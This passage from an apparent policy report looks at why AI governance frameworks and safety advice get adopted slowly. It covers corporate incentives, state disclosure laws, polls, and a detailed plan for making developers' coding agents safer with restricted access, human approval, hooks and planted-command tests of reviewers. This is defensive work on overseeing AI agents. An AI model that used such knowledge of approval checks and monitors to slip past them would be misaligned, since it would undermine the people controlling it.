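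That is progress on the early steps from publication to practice. But Ontario's hospitals also had nearly perfect checklist records, and data scientists filled in responsible AI templates after the work was done. To show that practice changed, researchers would need to find decisions that the framework changed, such as a delayed launch or a cancelled project.

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) explores why a company might use an AI governance framework without changing its decisions. In the study, a language model played four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person in charge of an AI system, and applied the framework to difficult cases. The simulated staff could generally turn the framework into tasks for their own jobs. They had more trouble getting warnings to someone with the authority to act, and getting decisions back to the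 people who had to carry them out.

The study used language models both to write and to score all 120 responses, so the result is only a hypothesis about real companies. The hypothesis is plausible, because Michigan's programme to reduce catheter infections gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

### Why a company may reject advice it believes

A company can agree with safety advice and still lose money by following it. Suppose a month of extra tests costs a developer $50 million and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. On average, the tests prevent $1 billion of damage, 20 times their cost. But if the developer is worth $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the tests save it only $20 million on average and leave it $30 million worse off.

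Competition makes this worse. If a rival releases a similar model during that month, the careful company loses more customers by waiting, and the delay prevents less harm because the accident could happen with the rival's model instead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its safety standards, others have a market incentive to do the same.

More information about the danger may therefore change little. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have said in interviews that the chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly 10–25%, yet their companies have kept developing AI. These leaders may believe that a less careful company would take their place, or they may not have meant the numbers very seriously.

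*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of such companies are now calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. One would expect this from companies that would accept a limit if it also applied to their rivals, though asking for a limit is much easier than observing one. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, which is the same problem between countries.

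### What the state disclosure laws change

California, New York and Illinois have turned part of this voluntary system into law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and implement a framework for their most advanced models, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. All three states require frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

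Illinois goes furthest. Developers there must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also arrange yearly independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

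The laws change companies' incentives in two ways. California's attorney general can now enforce civil penalties against companies that break the rules (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). And a developer that publishes its framework and reports its accidents no longer puts itself at a disadvantage, because its large rivals have to do the same.

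But the laws let the companies decide most of what they promise. Singer and colleagues defend this as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If governments make detailed rules too early, they may entrench bad ones, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules. The Treasury pressed the Evans safety guard on steamboats before there was a reliable alloy for it, which is a good argument for this caution.

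However, a company can comply by promising less. When a developer significantly changes its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification can explain why the framework changed without listing what changed. Companies' accounts of their revisions left out 60% of significant changes across three revisions before the law took effect and 67% across five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they show no improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Otherwise, an auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its latest framework will miss any promise the company has dropped.

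Outsiders may also struggle to discover that a company has broken a promise. California's law protects some employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. For safety guidance, the most useful part of these laws may be the compulsory incident reports, because they will let officials learn from more accidents.

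### What a worried public can do

Most Americans are already uneasy about AI, so a campaign doesn't need to make them so. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. A similar share said the same about protecting workers, so many people who say "too fast" may be worried about losing their jobs rather than about humans losing control of AI.

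Guidance can give people ways to reduce the risks of their own AI use, such as keeping passwords out of a chatbot or checking its medical advice with a pharmacist. But these steps don't affect whether a company loses control of a powerful model. A more frightening leaflet will not help someone worried about that because, like the fourth-floor tenant with nowhere to put a generator, they have no way to act on the warning.

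People can take part in the public debate by asking a legislator to support a particular bill, answering a government consultation, or asking their employer what its AI agents have access to. Each of these has a small chance of making a difference. If 10,000 letters raise a bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, each letter raises it by one in a million on average. Writing one could still be worth ten minutes if the law affects millions of people, but guidance should describe the letter as a contribution to a decision rather than a way for people to protect themselves.

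The messenger should probably not be a political party. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Most supporters of both parties thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Views on AI have therefore not become as tied to party identity as views on climate change, but a partisan campaign could change that.

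### How AI differs from boilers and surgery

The science behind cleaning one's hands before surgery is settled, but AI experts still disagree about basic questions. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks. An agency that mixes advice about today's software with advice based on disputed forecasts may lead sceptical readers to ignore both. It would do better to state which claim each piece of advice depends on.

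Serious AI accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether advice works. Catheter infections in Michigan were common enough for hospitals to see a clear improvement within 18 months. Suppose one software team in 1,000 has an AI disaster each year and some advice halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need

7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

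teams in each of two groups for a year. Researchers therefore have to measure something more common, such as how many agents have access they don't need.

AI advice can go out of date within months, but some of it lasts longer. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 guidelines in developers' own terms, based on what 860 people at Microsoft said in 2025 about where they did and didn't want AI in their work. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. On average, they rated a guideline as clear 92% of the time, as relevant 91% of the time, and as one they wanted to adopt 89% of the time.

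These guidelines are not official, and nobody had rated them in 2025, so the study can't show whether support rose or fell. People who dislike surveys about AI probably didn't answer, and only 41 respondents worked at Pfizer. The ratings also measure approval rather than behaviour. For example, 94% wanted to adopt a guideline that developers should make AI hold consequential changes until a person signs them off. Yet 64% of the developers in Wu's survey, from the same two months, often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

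The guidelines probably lasted because they are general. "Get a person's approval for consequential changes" still made sense in 2026, while the more specific advice to approve every command no longer matched the default in Claude Code. Guidance could therefore state a lasting principle and list the current settings on a separate page with an expiry date.

Finally, the companies that sell AI write much of the advice on using it safely. They know the product best, but they have reasons to make its dangers look manageable and to prefer advice that doesn't slow customers down. Cadwallader Evans had a similar conflict of interest when he wrote a pamphlet on boiler explosions and sold the remedy. Such a conflict doesn't make the advice wrong, but it makes independent tests more valuable.

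### A plan for advice on coding agents

Suppose a company has 400 developers in 40 teams of ten, all using coding agents. Its security staff want them to follow three pieces of advice:

1. Give the agent access only to the files and systems its task requires.
2. Have a person approve any action that deletes data, changes live systems, alters who has access, or sends confidential information outside the company.
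3. Make the agent deliver its work in pieces small enough for a person to review.

This advice resembles both the official guidance and what developers told Choudhuri and colleagues they wanted. Of those developers, 86% wanted to adopt a guideline that prohibits AI from independently changing live systems, critical infrastructure or access controls. But evidence about AI is available for only part of the plan to spread the advice.

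| Step | Evidence from AI | Evidence borrowed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline measurement | Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands | Hidden observation of hand cleaning |
| Interviews | Interviews with developers and data scientists | Radon interviews and the Cumbrian farmers |
| Effort per day | Developers' complaints about constant requests | Herley's arithmetic on passwords and phishing |
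| Safe default | Anthropic's replacement of most approval requests | Roll bars on new tractors, with the car interlock as a warning |
| Messenger | Very little | Local scientists in Cumbria, doctors and nurses in Michigan |
| Field trial | Only surveys and artificial tests | The Norwegian checklist trial |
| Stopping rule | Anthropic's change of default | NIST's withdrawal of its password rules |

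### Finding where the advice gets lost

The company should start by measuring what developers do now. It can find out from its own records which agents can reach live systems. To test developers' attention, it could tell staff that tests will happen at some point, then replace the text of one harmless approval request with a dangerous command, as Anthropic did. If 14% of the 400 developers reject the command, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.

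A short questionnaire and the records could then show where the advice gets lost. The results might look like this:

| Step | Developers remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Received the advice | 300 | 75% |
| Opened it | 150 | 50% |
| Understood it | 120 | 80% |
| Believed it | 90 | 75% |
| Thought it worth the effort | 80 | 89% |
| Followed it | 30 | 38% |
| Still followed it three months later | 24 | 80% |

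Uptake is 24 out of 400, or 6%. An email that everyone opened would double this to 12% at most, if the later steps stayed the same. The biggest loss comes when people who agree with the advice try to follow it, so the company should find out what stops them.

About 15 or 20 interviews would be a reasonable start. The interviewer might ask, "What could go wrong when the agent works by itself?" and "Take me through the last request you approved." Some developers might say that they can undo anything the agent does because the company keeps every earlier version of the code. They would be only partly right, because restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the agent leaks a password.

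Other developers may have found a fault in the advice. If an agent with restricted access can't run a team's tests, the team will give it more access, even if they understand the danger. Security staff should make it possible to run the tests with restricted access before they write more guidance.

### Counting the effort and setting the default

If each developer gets five high-risk requests a day and spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take 10 hours per developer over 240 working days, or 4,000 hours across the company's 400 developers. If the company and its customers lose 10,000 hours to a serious accident, the reviews must prevent more than two accidents every five years to save time overall. The company can only guess how many accidents the reviews would prevent, but it can compare that guess with this threshold.

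Some of the developers in Choudhuri's study doubted that people could keep up with reviewing AI's work, and one had a second AI model check it before colleagues did. Choudhuri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this will be enough. The company could set a limit of, say, ten approval requests a day. If requests exceed that limit, the security staff would have to shorten the list of actions that need approval or block some of those actions.

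Restricted access should be the default, so that developers get it without reading anything. One developer in the study wanted controls "enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)". A hook is a program that runs automatically at a set point and can block an action, whereas a prompt is an instruction the agent may not follow. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest turning their guidelines into instruction files for agents. That would be easy, but a hook is safer for the most dangerous actions.

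Developers may disable the default if it gets in their way, as drivers did with the seat-belt interlock. The company therefore needs a quick way to grant exceptions and should record each one. If ten teams ask for the same exception, the default is probably wrong.

### Choosing a messenger and running the trial

A respected developer on each team is probably a better messenger than the security office or the company that sells the agent. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which peers helped to spread other software tools, but precautions may spread differently. The messenger should be able to change the settings or reach someone who can. They should also say openly what nobody knows yet, like the scientists the Cumbrian farmers came to trust.

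For the trial, the company could divide its 40 teams at random into four groups of ten and introduce the new default and messenger to one group each month. Halfway through, 20 teams would have them and 20 would still be waiting. Each developer would then get one more planted command. The new settings should leave that command to human judgement, so that the test measures how developers respond and not just what the software blocks.

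Teammates tend to copy each other, which makes 200 developers in teams less informative than 200 strangers. If the correlation within teams is 0.1, they are worth about

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 105

independent people. A comparison of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 30% in the share who reject the command, but would probably miss a rise to 20%. The company should also track unnecessary access, exceptions, bypassed controls and time lost, and measure everything again six months later.

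### When to withdraw the advice

The company should decide before the trial what results would make it drop the advice, because the people who wrote it will find reasons to keep it afterwards. One test is whether human review still adds much. Suppose developers catch 20% of dangerous commands and an automated check catches 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the two together catch

1 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 84%

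The 4,000 hours of review then add only four percentage points. That might be worthwhile for commands that could destroy customers' records, but not for the rest of the list.

The company could also agree to suspend a rule if more than a quarter of teams bypass it, or immediately if following it causes an accident, as the 1838 instruction to open the safety valve may have done. Someone who neither wrote the advice nor sells the agent should decide whether to suspend a rule. Every rule should lapse after six months unless that person renews it, since the agent may work quite differently by then.

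When a rule lapses, security staff should tell everyone who received it and remove it from the settings, training pages and audit forms. Otherwise it may stay in use, as NIST's old password rules did on many websites.
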